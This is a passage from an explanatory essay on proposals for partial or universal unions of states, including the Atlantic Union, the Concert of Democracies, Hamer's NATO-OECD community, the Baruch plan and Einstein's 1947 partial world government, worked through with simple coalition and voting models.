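Streit asked a few similar states to share many powers, including those over currency and trade, while the United World Federalists asked every state to share only control over war, which governments guard more closely than almost anything else. The Soviet Union showed no interest, and Moscow radio called Cord Meyer, the federalists' first president, "the fig leaf of American imperialism". Moscow had some reason to be suspicious even of a union open to everyone, since the United States could usually count on a majority in the UN of the 1940s and might expect one in a world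 legislature too.

If a state refused to join, supporters of a universal union could either wait or, as Albert Einstein was prepared to do, begin without it. Waiting left the danger in place, but beginning without the Soviet Union would still have produced a partial union and would have excluded the state whose weapons the Americans feared most.

### Two resolutions in Congress

Both movements took their plans to Congress in 1949. The world federation resolution had 111 sponsors in the House and 22 in the Senate. Some 8,000 people came to a rally for it in New York that June. Soon afterwards, Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee and other supporters of Streit introduced the Atlantic Union resolution. Kefauver recalled in his 1960 introduction to Streit's *Union Now* (1940) that the resolution asked the United States to call a convention of delegates to explore how to unite the democracies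 more closely, "federally or otherwise". He thought the new NATO alliance would prove as inadequate as the UN.

Neither resolution would have transferred any power, since the world federalists' text only declared a goal and the Atlantic text only called for a meeting. But the State Department opposed both when a Senate subcommittee heard the rival camps in February 1950, and Congress adopted neither. The Korean War began four months after the hearings, and the prospect of a federation that included the Soviet Union almost disappeared.

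Yoder blames the world federalists for much of their own decline. When nationalists accused them of disloyalty, they tried to prove that they were good Americans. They had argued that the nation-state was the danger, but they ended up recommending the UN as a way to restrain the Soviet Union. Meyer joined the CIA in 1951. Yoder may be right that they gave up their best argument, but even a bolder campaign could not have succeeded without Moscow's consent.

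The Atlantic campaign lasted longer. Members of parliament from the NATO countries began meeting yearly in 1955 and endorsed a convention in 1957, and Congress authorised one in 1960. The delegates met in Paris in January 1962 and proposed a permanent high council, a stronger assembly and a court, but not a federation. Governments did not carry out the plan. Members of Congress kept introducing Atlantic resolutions into the 1970s, and in the 2000s other writers revived part of the idea as a concert of democracies.

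The partial plan thus got further than the universal one, though mainly because its supporters settled for less. It also became more openly directed against an enemy. In 1939 Streit was willing to admit the Soviet Union, even with its soviets and state-owned economy, once it guaranteed a free press and other basic rights. The cover of his *Freedom's Frontier* (1961) advertised a way "to end the Communist danger without war".

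### Breadth and depth

Political scientists describe the choice between Streit's plan and the universal one as a trade-off between breadth, the number of members, and depth, how far an agreement changes what they would otherwise have done. The usual view is that more members mean a shallower agreement, because the terms have to suit the least willing.

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that the order in which states join can reduce this trade-off. In their model, states differ in how much cooperation they want, but all members must follow the same policy. A group that begins with the keenest states and admits others later, in order of keenness, tends to cooperate more deeply than one that begins with every state, even when the two groups end up with the same members.

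For example, suppose nine states are setting a common safety rule, with strictness measured from 0 to 100. One state wants 90, the next 80, and so on down to 10. There is no rule at first, and any change, up or down, needs the votes of two-thirds of the members. They change the rule in small steps until no further step can win enough votes.

Each step takes the agreement of two-thirds of the members. If all nine states begin together, six must agree, and the sixth-keenest wants to stop at 40, so the rule goes no further. If the three keenest begin alone, two must agree, and the rule reaches 80. The other six then join one at a time. Each newcomer would like a looser rule, but loosening it also takes two-thirds, so the founders can block this for a while. When all nine are in, the rule has fallen only to 60.

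| Members | Strictness if these members begin together | Strictness if three begin and the rest join one by one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 60 | 80 |
| 7 | 50 | 70 |
| 9 | 40 | 60 |

The advantage in this example comes from the voting rule. If a simple majority of the nine could change the policy, it would end at 50 whichever way they began, because the newcomers could undo what the founders had agreed. Streit wanted his union to admit new members by simple majority and give them full equality, so founders who cared about depth would have had to protect it in the constitution.

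Michael Gilligan went further in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), arguing that the trade-off arises from the assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. If members can take on different obligations, a reluctant state can join and do a little without holding back the others. In the example, the keenest state could follow a rule of 90 while the least keen followed one of 10. Many treaties work somewhat like this. The 1987 Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten more years to phase out the main chemicals that deplete the ozone layer.

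Gilligan's solution suits tasks that states can divide up, such as cutting tariffs or pollution. It would have helped Streit much less, because a currency, a customs union and a single defence force need largely common rules, and he defined a union as a government whose laws apply equally to every individual. The solution also works badly for a ban on something that one careless or hostile state could use to harm everyone, because the danger depends mostly on the state with the weakest obligations.

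Outsiders are passive in both models. In Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's model, states outside the group follow their own policies until they join. In Gilligan's, members have less reason to keep anyone out, but a state that stays out still only sets its own policy. Neither model includes the possibility that outsiders form an alliance, build weapons against the union or pay its members to leave. Streit at least considered that they might, but assumed they would be too weak to succeed.

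The result changes if outsiders organise. Suppose the union has grown to five members with a rule of 80, and the other four states form their own group, which uses the same voting procedure and settles on a rule of 20. The average across all nine is about 53, still better than the 40 they would have reached by beginning together. If the danger is a pollutant that adds up across countries, starting with the willing was the better choice. But if one accident or attack anywhere could harm everyone, the weakest rule matters most, and it is now 20 instead of 40. It could fall further if the second group fears the first and drops its precautions to catch up. Beginning with everyone would have avoided this only if all nine had agreed to join and obey, and states may refuse, as the Soviet Union did in the 1940s.

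## How could a union of democracies divide the world into two camps, and could its rules prevent this?

Critics of a union of democracies fear that the states it leaves out will band together against it. For the world to divide into two camps this way, several things must happen in turn. The union must exclude some governments from something that matters to them. Those governments must see the union as a threat, begin to arm, and ally with each other instead of making separate agreements with it. The two groups must press undecided states to take sides, and politicians must find that they benefit from the conflict. A union's rules could interrupt this sequence at several points, and some advocates have written rules for that purpose.

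### From exclusion to rival camps

Whether outsiders turn against a union depends more on what they think it is for than on their exclusion from it. Switzerland is outside the EU and almost surrounded by its members, but does not arm against them. Kishore Mahbubani, a former Singaporean ambassador to the UN, argued in *The Dangers of Democratic Delusions* (2009) that most people outside the West would see a league of democracies as an attempt to prolong Western domination. He wrote that the Chinese remember the Opium War, and that Muslims notice Washington has never pressed Saudi Arabia to become a democracy. He expected the same distrust in Muslim democracies such as Indonesia and Turkey.

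Even a union with purely defensive aims can alarm its neighbours. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how steps that make one state safer often make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain kept a large navy to protect its shipping. Its foreign secretary argued that a superior German fleet would allow Germany's army to conquer Britain, while a superior British fleet would not help Britain reach Berlin. Jervis thought this was only half right, because British ships could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade.

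The dilemma gets worse when governments cannot imagine that anyone might fear them. At the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that a country that felt threatened by it should remember the proverb "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. By this reasoning, a Soviet objection could only be a sign of guilt. Jervis also described the opposite mistake. In the 1930s, British leaders were so anxious not to provoke an insecure Germany that they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

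A union of democracies would worsen the security dilemma because of its size. Jervis argued that states can all feel secure together only if each expects to have allies and to face few enemies at once, since hardly any state can fight off several neighbours alone. A union of most of the world's strong states would take that assurance away from every state outside it. Jervis added that a state whose safety rests on superior power can also use that power to exploit others. The governments in Berlin and Moscow would have seen Streit's "unbalance of power" this way. Admitting only democracies would add to the problem, because states fear defeat more when the winner's values are very different from their own.

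Undecided states then come under pressure. A government that thinks another country's politics affect its own safety may interfere there to create what Jervis called an "ideological buffer zone". The Austrian statesman Metternich claimed a right to supervise the small Italian states on these grounds. If countries choose sides according to their type of government, any election or coup in a neutral country can shift the balance, so both camps have a reason to meddle. Mahbubani gave the example of India, which was at first inclined to join the Western campaign to isolate Myanmar's military rulers but decided against it because isolation would have driven Myanmar towards China.

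Some people also gain from a divided world. A ruler who would lose office under the union's terms can call membership surrender, and a politician inside the union can win votes or military budgets by warning about the enemy. Jervis noted that cooperation is harder when conflict abroad has domestic effects that people welcome, or when a military-industrial complex makes arms valuable in themselves. Speeches on each side then confirm the other's suspicions, and the process can repeat.

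### Does a union need an enemy?

The American political scientist William Riker gave reason to think that hostility may be a precondition of union as well as a side effect. In *Federalism: Origin, Operation, Significance* (1964), he treated a federation as a bargain between politicians. Those who offer the bargain want to control more territory, usually to meet a military or diplomatic threat or to prepare for aggression of their own. Those who accept it give up some independence in return for protection or a share of the gains. Riker thought no federation forms without these motives.

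Military threats are so common, however, that a scholar who looks for one can find it behind almost any federation. Riker traced the Nigerian federation of 1954 to the ambitions of Kwame Nkrumah's Ghana, even though Ghana was a British colony until 1957. His theory also does not explain why states that share a threat sometimes federate but more often only form an alliance.

In *Uniting States*, Parent (2011) described voluntary unions as "balancing coalitions of last resort", which states enter when weaker arrangements will not protect them. In his account, the threat must be severe, have no end in sight and affect the partners about equally. Schwartz (2019), in *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union*, objects that Parent overlooked some unions, including the United Arab Republic, which Egypt and Syria formed in 1958. Schwartz attributes that union to threats inside the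 two countries and to their leaders' personal interests. It is a fair counterexample, although the union did not last, as Syria left in 1961.

European integration is a more important test, because many people who want a union of democracies take it as their model. They usually describe it as a plan to end the wars between France and Germany. E-IR's *Integrating under Threat* summarises Sebastian Rosato's argument that weak Western European states integrated because the Soviet Union was the only great power left in Europe, and that their institutions would last only as long as that distribution of power. But after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the Europeans created a common currency and expanded their union from 12 states to 28. A shared enemy may matter more for founding a union than for keeping it together.

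If Riker and Parent are even roughly right, a union of democracies will probably form only when its members already fear an outsider. The world would then already be divided when the union was founded, though the union could still deepen that division. Their theory suggests that a universal union is even less likely, because it would have no outsiders to fear. This supports Niebuhr's doubts about uniting the world through fear of a weapon.

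### When one group forms and when two do

A small model shows when outsiders would join a union and when they would stay in a group of their own. It has ten equal states, each of which gains one unit of benefit for every other member of its group. Five are democracies that have formed a union, and the other five have formed a second group, so every state gains 4 units. The union admits any state that meets its terms, but meeting them, for example by holding free elections or obeying a common court, reduces the newcomer's benefit by c. The model assumes that the democracies never leave, because the second group would make them give up their freedoms.

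An outsider that joins the union alone will have five partners and get 5 − c, which is more than its present 4 if c is below 1. Its old partners then get only 3 each and the union becomes more attractive, so the rest follow until all ten belong.

If c is 3, the first to move would get only 2, and nobody moves.

| Outsider to join | If it stays | If it joins, with c = 3 | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
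| First | 4 | 2 | Just over 2 |
| Second | 3 | 3 | Very small |
| Third | 2 | 4 | None |
| Fourth | 1 | 5 | None |
| Fifth | 0 | 6 | None |

The two groups of five are stable, although every state would be better off in a single group. If all five outsiders joined the founders at the same time, each outsider would get 9 − 3 = 6 and each founder would get 9. This resembles the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau that Jervis used to explain why states fail to cooperate. Hunters who work together will catch a stag and eat well, but each will chase a rabbit instead if he doubts the others will stay at their posts.

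If the founders paid the first entrant just over 2 units and the second a very small amount, that would be enough to bring in everyone. They can afford this because the first entrant alone is worth one unit to each founder, or 5 in total.

The first entrant needs this payment only because the others might not follow. If it were sure they would, it would expect to end up with 6 and would join without payment. The union could therefore promise to compensate it only if the others stayed out. If the promise worked, it would cost the union very little. Jervis described a similar plan in white-ruled Rhodesia to guarantee white residents a fair price for their property if they left. He thought it would make them more likely to stay, because nobody would need to sell before the neighbours did. The union could also negotiate with all five outsiders at once. They would agree to join together without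 payment for any c below 5, whereas separate unpaid offers work only when c is below 1.

The outcome also depends on whether the union invites the outsiders before they organise. If they have not yet formed a group, each gets 0 alone, and the first will join a union of five for any c below 5. The same terms of entry can therefore produce one group or two, so a union has reason to publish them on the day it is founded.

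Payments have limits, however. Above c = 10, bringing in all five outsiders costs more than the 25 units that the founders gain from it. The second group can also pay its members to stay. If one partner leaves, the other four members lose one unit each, so they could pay that partner up to 4 to stay, raising its total to 8. Founders who paid out their whole immediate gain of 5 could offer it only 7. A strong state at the head of the second group might therefore outbid the founders, even though its partners would have done better in a single union.

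The outsiders may also face different costs of joining. Suppose the cost is 3 for four of them but 20 for the fifth, whose rulers would lose power in a free election. The same small payments bring in the four but leave the fifth outside. The world is no longer divided into two camps, but if the fifth state has the weapon that everyone fears, the union has failed to gain the member it most needed.

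So far, neither group has harmed the other. Now suppose that each state also loses one unit for every member of the other group, because it has to arm against them. With two groups of five, each state gets 4 − 5 = −1. The first outsider to join the union gets 5 − 3 − 4 = −2, so it needs a payment of just over 1 instead of just over 2, and the second joins without any payment. States that can meet the terms therefore have more reason to join. But a state that cannot meet them becomes more exposed with each departure, and it can respond only by building more arms and looking harder for allies. Some outsiders could therefore join, as Streit hoped, while others armed, as his critics feared.

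Trade economists have modeled this problem in more detail. *Free-Trade Areas and Welfare* (Yi 1998) restates a result from Yi's earlier work on customs unions, whose members trade freely with each other and set a common tariff on everyone else. Yi assumes that all countries are alike and compares two rules for admitting members. If any country may join, the only stable outcome is one union of the whole world. If every existing member must agree, the usual outcome is two unions of unequal size. This happens because a large union can use its common tariff to get better terms from outsiders, so it gains by keeping some countries out.

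The founders in the ten-state model would never turn a newcomer away, because every newcomer makes them better off. Real founders may be more like those in Yi's model. The EU and NATO both give every member a veto on new members, so if existing members decide who qualifies, a government outside has some reason to doubt a promise of open entry.

Richard Baldwin's *A Domino Theory of Regionalism* (1993) explains how a trading bloc can grow without paying countries to join. As the bloc expands, exporters in the countries outside lose more business and lobby harder for entry, and each new member adds to the losses of those still outside. Baldwin had in mind countries such as Sweden and Finland, which applied to join the European Community when it was completing its single market. This pressure does not always succeed, as Norway's voters showed when they rejected membership in 1994.

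The result that open entry leads to a single union also depends on the members being alike. *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms* (Belleflamme, 1998), which studies companies instead of countries, shows that two groups can be stable under open entry when the members differ. In the ten-state model, too, the groups stay separate because democracies and other states have different costs.

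However, Asheim, Froyn and colleagues (2006), in *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control*, found that two regional climate agreements can keep more countries cooperating than one global treaty. In their model, countries punish a member that breaks its promise by temporarily suspending their own emissions cuts. This also hurts the countries imposing the punishment, and if too many take part, they would rather forgive the offender. Two smaller groups can each make a believable threat because fewer countries take part in each punishment.

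Finus and Rundshagen (2009), in *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games*, likewise found that exclusive agreements are easier to sustain than open ones when outsiders benefit from them. A country outside a climate treaty enjoys cleaner air without cutting its own pollution, so it has no reason to fear the treaty and little reason to join. Whether a second group is a danger depends on what the groups do, because two groups that cut pollution each gain from the other's success, while two military unions each lose from it.

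### The Concert of Democracies

The foreign-policy scholars Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay proposed a Concert of Democracies in the 2000s and estimated that about 60 countries would qualify. The Princeton Project on National Security endorsed a similar body in 2006, and John McCain, the 2008 Republican presidential candidate, called for a League of Democracies. They wanted democracies to be able to act on problems such as the killings in Darfur when the UN failed to.

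Schlesinger (2009), in *Why a League of Democracies Will Not Work*, replied that such a league would deepen the divide between democracies and authoritarian states and could undo efforts to reduce conflict between the great powers. The league's orders would mostly concern non-members, which would have no duty to obey them. He doubted that it could organise sanctions on Iran without China and Russia. He also argued that a league probably could not have negotiated the 1975 Helsinki agreement, in which the Soviet Union and its allies accepted human rights principles.

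The Helsinki example is weaker than it looks, because NATO and its Soviet counterpart, the Warsaw Pact, had already opposed each other for twenty years when their members negotiated the agreement. The conference also included neutral countries. A partial union can apparently still make agreements with its rivals if both meet in another forum. A league that replaced the UN as that forum would be more dangerous.

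Schlesinger would have preferred a caucus of democracies within the UN. More than eighty states formed one in 2004. It grew out of a meeting of 106 governments, including Egypt and Qatar, in Warsaw in 2000. The caucus helped keep Belarus and Sri Lanka off the Human Rights Council. It has alarmed few outsiders, partly because it admitted members so freely and partly because it cannot make rules for anyone.

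The philosopher Davenport (2009), in *For a Federation of Democracies*, answered that the league's real fault was weakness. He borrowed Hamilton's argument against confederations and called for a federation with majority voting, an elected legislature and no vetoes. The federation would take over the Security Council's main role. It would begin with at least fifty states from every continent, including Russia, to show that it was not a larger NATO. China could join once it held free national elections. Governments that respected more basic rights without being full democracies could become associate members, with a right to be consulted but no vote on most matters.

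Associate membership could do more to prevent two camps than Davenport claimed. In the ten-state model, an outsider hesitates to join the union because it would have to give up its four existing partners. If it could keep them as an associate, it would join whenever the benefits outweighed the lighter obligations of associate membership. States with ties to both groups would also have a strong interest in preventing conflict between them. But this works only if neither group demands loyalty, and the union would demand it first in military matters, since it could not share its plans with a rival's ally.

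Davenport also denied that a federation needs universal membership to be legitimate, because dictatorships give their people no voice at the UN. This is a reasonable argument about who has the right to make law, but it does not reduce the danger of rival blocs, since a government with no right to speak for its people can still control nuclear weapons.

Davenport was too confident that the outsiders would not combine. Another critic, Charles Kupchan, had warned of a "league of dictators", and Davenport replied that communist dictatorships and Islamic theocracies could never form an alliance. Since then, Iran and North Korea have both armed Russia for its war in Ukraine, and Iran has joined the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which China and Russia lead. This cooperation is well short of a federation of autocracies, and it happened although nobody had founded a federation of democracies.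 But it shows that governments with little in common can work together against the same opponents.

Mahbubani raised a different problem, that many democracies might stay out. He pointed out that during the Cold War the United States had sided with communist China and Pakistan's military rulers against democratic India, so Indians had learned that strategic interests come before shared values. He added that almost no democracy outside the West supported the league. If he was right, the union's boundary would separate the West from everyone else. That would leave more people outside the union and make its claim to act for democracy harder to believe.

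### Hamer's safeguards

Chris Hamer, an Australian physicist and world federalist, has tried to design a union of democracies that outsiders would not fear. In *How Do We Get There from Here?*, Hamer (2015) proposed combining NATO with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of mostly rich democracies that studies economic policy. NATO would become the security arm of a World Community of Democratic Nations and admit countries such as Japan and Australia. The OECD would channel money to poorer members. A Supreme Council would decide by qualified majority, and a court would settle disputes.

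Hamer counted 22 countries that belonged to both NATO and the OECD, six that belonged only to NATO and twelve that belonged only to the OECD. A neutral country such as Austria could therefore take part in the economic arm without joining the military one. Hamer expected the community to grow by successive treaties, as the EU had, until it became a world federation.

Hamer admitted that countries outside the community might come to see it as an enemy, and wrote that it should avoid such polarisation "at all costs". His main safeguards address different steps in this polarisation.

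| Step | Hamer's safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Any democracy at peace with its neighbours may apply | Rulers who would lose power in a free election |
| Suspicion of motive | Square-root voting, so that the United States cannot dominate | Outsiders still have no vote |
| Arming out of fear | No intervention in a non-member without the Security Council's approval | The community's strength, and its duty to defend new members |
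| Counter-organisation | Development funds for poorer states that join | Counter-offers, and rulers whom money cannot compensate |
| Pressure on neutrals | None directly; the funds make joining more attractive | Rival offers, and interference in neutral countries' politics |
| Leaders who gain from division | None | The whole problem |

The promise not to intervene is the strongest of these because members would have to give something up. Hamer accepted that it would give Russia and China a veto over the community's interventions, and he expected some Americans to object. It would also deny supporters of a Concert of Democracies much of what they wanted, a way around that veto. *A World Community of Democratic Nations based on NATO and the OECD?*, his later version of the plan for Democracy Without Borders, calls for an explicit public declaration.

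However, Russia and China would have reason to doubt a declaration, because NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Security Council's approval. They would probably find the promise more convincing if the founding treaty contained it, every member had to agree to change it, and the community's court could enforce it. They would also look at the community's forces, since an army equipped mainly to defend its own territory is less alarming than one that can invade.

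A more serious difficulty is that open entry can undermine the promise. The community would defend any member under attack, and it would not need the Security Council's permission, because the UN Charter allows collective self-defence. If a country on Russia's border became a democracy and joined, the community's military guarantee, and perhaps its troops, would reach the Russian frontier. This would reassure the new member but alarm Russia, even though the community had not intervened anywhere. The community could let such countries join its economic arm first and limit foreign forces on their territory, but a country that wants to join because it fears its neighbour may not accept weaker protection.

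The development funds, an idea Hamer took from the EU, correspond to the payments in the ten-state model. They should work best on poor countries whose governments could survive a free election. But a rival power could see the money as an attempt to buy its partners, and might respond with loans or weapons. Giving applicants the money while they still had ties to the other side would look less like a bribe to change camps, and would make the terms easier to meet.

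Hamer's voting rule comes from a result that the British scientist Lionel Penrose published in 1946. A voter can change a national result only when the other votes split almost evenly. If people vote independently, as though each were tossing a coin, the chance of an even split among P voters falls in proportion to 1/√P. A voter in a country of 100 million therefore has one tenth of the chance of a voter in a country of 1 million. To give both voters equal influence in an international council, the larger country needs only about ten times the smaller one's voting power, although it has a hundred times as many people. The rule is only approximate because real voters follow parties and react to the same events, so their votes are not independent.

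Hamer noted that the EU had once reached a result similar to the square-root rule by bargaining. Under the Treaty of Nice, Germany had 29 votes and Malta 3, though Germany had about 200 times as many people. For his own community, Hamer proposed to base votes on the square root of each member's financial contribution instead of its population. India has about four times the population of the United States, so if it joined, a rule based on population would give it twice as many votes. Hamer thought that the United States, which pays most of NATO's costs, would expect the largest say.

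Suppose one member contributes 64 units, four contribute 9 each and five newcomers contribute 1 each. The largest contributor pays 61% of the total, so it could decide everything alone if votes were proportional to contributions. Under the square-root rule, it has 8 of the 25 votes, or 32%, while the newcomers together have 20% of the votes for 5% of the money.

Each country's share of the votes would depend heavily on which contributions counted. In 2024 the United States and Germany each paid about 16% of NATO's common budget, which would have given them equal votes. But the United States spent about ten times as much as Germany on defence, and by that measure it would have had about three times as many votes.

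Hamer would also let a member that lost a vote stay out of an operation, if its parliament agreed. Together with the voting rule, this might reassure Europeans and Australians who feared that the United States would drag them into its wars, and it might attract some of the doubtful democracies that Mahbubani described. It would reassure the governments in Moscow and Beijing much less, because although the United States could not command the community alone, it would need only some of its closest allies to form a majority.

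None of the safeguards deals with politicians who gain from hostility, and later changes to the proposals show how hard that is to do. In 2015 Hamer recommended his community mainly as a way for democracies to share the costs of keeping the peace, and he wanted to calm Russian and Chinese fears. Hamer's *Integrate Democracies First* (2021) argued that its members needed to work together to deter China. Davenport also changed his emphasis. In 2009 he wanted Russia among the founders, but the summary of his later book, *A League of Democracies*, calls for a "united front" against dictatorships and presents Russia and China as growing threats. It keeps associate membership and allows that Russia might join one day.

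Both men were responding to real events, including Russia's seizure of Crimea and China's suppression of democracy in Hong Kong. Their case for union came to depend on a threat, which would not have surprised Riker. But the threat makes the safeguards harder to keep, because a government that persuaded its voters to join a union to deter China will struggle to explain why China should have a veto over what that union does.

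## What did the debate over the atomic bomb show?

Hamer and Davenport ended up recommending a union against states they had once hoped to reassure. In 1947, Albert Einstein had tried to avoid that outcome. He wanted a world government to control the atomic bomb but thought the Soviet Union might refuse to join, so he set out rules by which other countries could begin without forming an alliance against the Soviet Union. By then, governments had spent more than a year negotiating over a narrower plan, the first serious attempt to put a new technology under a world authority.

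### An agency that would own the uranium

The plan began with a committee that the US State Department set up in January 1946 under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, led the committee's advisers, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. The Acheson-Lilienthal report came out that March.

The advisers did not think inspectors could control the bomb if each country ran its own atomic industry. The same uranium, and many of the same plants, could serve a power station or a bomb, so an inspector would have to guess what a government intended. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority control the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could operate small research reactors and other safer facilities under licence.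 A breach would be easy to recognise, because a national uranium mine would be illegal whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others would have plants nearby and time to respond.

This was an intermediate design, because the Authority would have had its own property and staff in every major country but power over only one industry. The report did not mention punishment. Its drafters did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history. They relied on transparency and cooperation instead, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory account.

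### Who would disarm first?

President Truman put the financier Bernard Baruch in charge of the negotiations, and Baruch presented a revised plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but added penalties for offences such as owning a bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he wanted a simple majority to decide on penalties, so that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment.

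Hamilton would have agreed that a law needs a penalty, but the only way to punish the Soviet Union was war, and other states could decide to fight it with or without a UN vote. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that Moscow could only see the clause removing the veto as an attempt to turn the UN into an alliance behind an American threat. The clause therefore added little protection and gave the Soviet government a good reason to reject the plan.

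Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban the bomb first and leave most controls until later. According to Nuremberg Media's *Baruch Plan on Nuclear Arms Control Presented to UN* (2021), the Soviet Union offered to join the American plan after such a ban if the Security Council kept authority over the commission.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
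|---|---|---|
| First step | Every country accepts the Authority and its inspectors | Every country bans the bomb |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up once controls work | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Inspection | Wide access from an early stage | Mainly at sites that governments declare |
| Punishment | A majority decides, with no veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own law; the Security Council keeps its veto |

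Each government wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Suppose Moscow would lose 3 units by opening its territory and ending its bomb project, and gain 5 from the end of the American arsenal. Under the American plan Moscow had to take its loss first, so it would expect to gain overall only if it thought the chance that Washington would later disarm was above 3/5. Under the Soviet plan Washington had to make a similar bet on Moscow, and neither government trusted the other enough to go first.

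Negotiators can sometimes solve this problem by breaking an exchange into small steps. If the two sides had traded in five equal stages, Moscow would have risked 0.6 units at a time instead of 3. But the American plan called for an early survey of the world's uranium, which would have let foreigners into closed parts of the Soviet Union, and Moscow could not have taken back what they learned. The last American bombs would also have been the hardest to give up, because a country with ten bombs is in a very strong position when nobody else has any.

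Both countries kept working on weapons during the talks. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946. On 25 December Soviet physicists started their first reactor. Five days later the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union then opposed it in the Security Council. The talks continued without result until 1949, and that August the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

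Nuremberg Media blames Washington for counting on a long monopoly, while the Carnegie Endowment (2005) stresses that Stalin was close to getting the bomb and would not accept limits. Both explanations are plausible, and together they suggest that a compromise was unlikely. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb project in August 1945, before the Americans had offered any plan. Even the milder Acheson-Lilienthal proposal would have put foreign staff in the Soviet Union. The U.S. Senate would probably have rejected anything much weaker than Baruch's terms. Baruch made it easier for Moscow to refuse, but a better negotiator would probably have failed too.

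Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from the debate over the atomic bomb that radical plans for control can win broad support when people fear a technology, but that this support may be weak and partly cynical. A government can back such a plan sincerely, or because it expects its rival to reject the plan and be blamed for it.

### Einstein's partial world government

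In 1945 Einstein wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to found a world government together. According to Time's *Einstein on Politics*, he suggested that the Soviet Union write the first draft of its constitution, because the other two had the secret of the bomb. He distrusted a gradual approach because the Americans would keep their secret while taking small steps.

By the autumn of 1947 he no longer counted on Moscow to join. In an open letter that the Mahurangi Magazine reprints, *To the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1947), Einstein called the UN a transitional system on the way to a world government. He wanted the General Assembly to have authority over the Security Council, to stay in session throughout the transition, and to consist of delegates whom the people elected directly. He thought the Soviet Union might accept a fair offer, perhaps with guarantees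 against always being in the minority. If it still refused, the others should go ahead on these conditions:

- They must first have made every sincere effort to win over the Soviet Union and its allies.
- The new government must cover at least two-thirds of the world's major industrial and economic areas.
- Its doors must stay open to every non-member, with complete equality for those who join.
- Non-members may send observers to all its meetings and constitutional conventions.
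- It "must never act as an alliance against the rest of the world".

Einstein (1947), in *Atomic War or Peace*, an essay for the *Atlantic*, proposed that the new government keep no military secrets and not penalise countries that stayed out. Members would keep only local police and could not secede. They would pool their armed forces, and soldiers would serve in mixed units outside their home countries. He wanted the government's powers limited to security if possible. He admitted that beginning without the Soviet Union involved "great peril", and that a ban on secession might lead to civil war.

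The founders could have met the two-thirds condition quite easily without the Soviet Union. Streit's fifteen democracies had come close to that share of steel and coal output before the war, and the war then wrecked much of German and Japanese industry. Einstein wanted a union strong enough to give up secrecy safely, but that strength would also have alarmed outsiders.

His best answer to this problem was openness. Soviet observers would have heard the union discuss its plans, and without military secrets it would have struggled to prepare a surprise attack. Openness is more convincing than a promise of peace, because a union that meant to attack would put its plans at risk by staying open. Openness could not have removed the fear completely, since a union that was peaceful in 1947 might have elected more aggressive leaders ten years later.

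Einstein also rejected Streit's rule that only democracies could join. He thought such a rule would worsen the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union without removing its cause, because the two would have been rivals even if both were capitalist or both communist. He required only that each country's people elect their representatives by secret ballot. The Soviet constitution of 1936 already provided for secret ballots, but voters had only one candidate. Einstein would have had to decide whether such an election met his requirement, which would have reopened the argument about democracy.

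### Moscow's reply

Four leading Soviet scientists answered Einstein in the Moscow magazine *New Times* that November. They were Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, Alexander Frumkin, Abram Ioffe and Nikolay Semyonov. They praised Einstein's science and his motives but argued that "world government" was a cover for the world supremacy of capitalist monopolies. They said the Soviet people had fought for their independence and would not hand it to a body that those monopolies controlled. They also thought direct elections would mean little in the colonies, because the imperial authorities would choose the delegates. Orwell had made a similar complaint about Streit.

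The Soviet scientists who replied to Einstein objected most strongly to his willingness to form a world government without the Soviet Union. In their view, this differed little from the plans of open American imperialists, who wanted to replace the UN with a new organisation if they could not control it. Einstein's proposals to keep membership open to the Soviet Union and let it send observers did not change their minds.

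Einstein accepted that the Soviet Union had reason to fear foreign attack, and he agreed with much of the Soviet scientists' criticism of capitalism. But he found it odd that they opposed anarchy in the economy so passionately while defending it between states. Unlimited sovereignty let every country keep the right to go to war, and after the bomb he saw no safety in that. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Einstein chaired, printed the scientists' text and his response together in 1948 as *Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions* and *A Reply to the Soviet Scientists*.

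The scientists' letter is poor evidence of what they privately believed. Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov note in *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain* that Vavilov's public duties in 1947 included warning colleagues against too much contact with the West. His brother, a famous geneticist, had died in a Soviet prison four years earlier. The letter also followed the party's position closely. The World Socialist Movement's *Notes by the Way* records that the Communist leader Andrei Zhdanov had already described world government as a slogan aimed specially at the Soviet Union. Einstein's safeguards might have reassured a government willing to consider joining, but Stalin's had rejected the idea in principle.

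Einstein's plan to found the union even if the Soviets refused could have made them either more or less likely to join. He thought that the Soviet government resisted changes it disliked but adapted once they had happened, so it might join a union that others had already founded. But announcing the plan in advance also made the original invitation look less sincere.

### Russell's case for pressure

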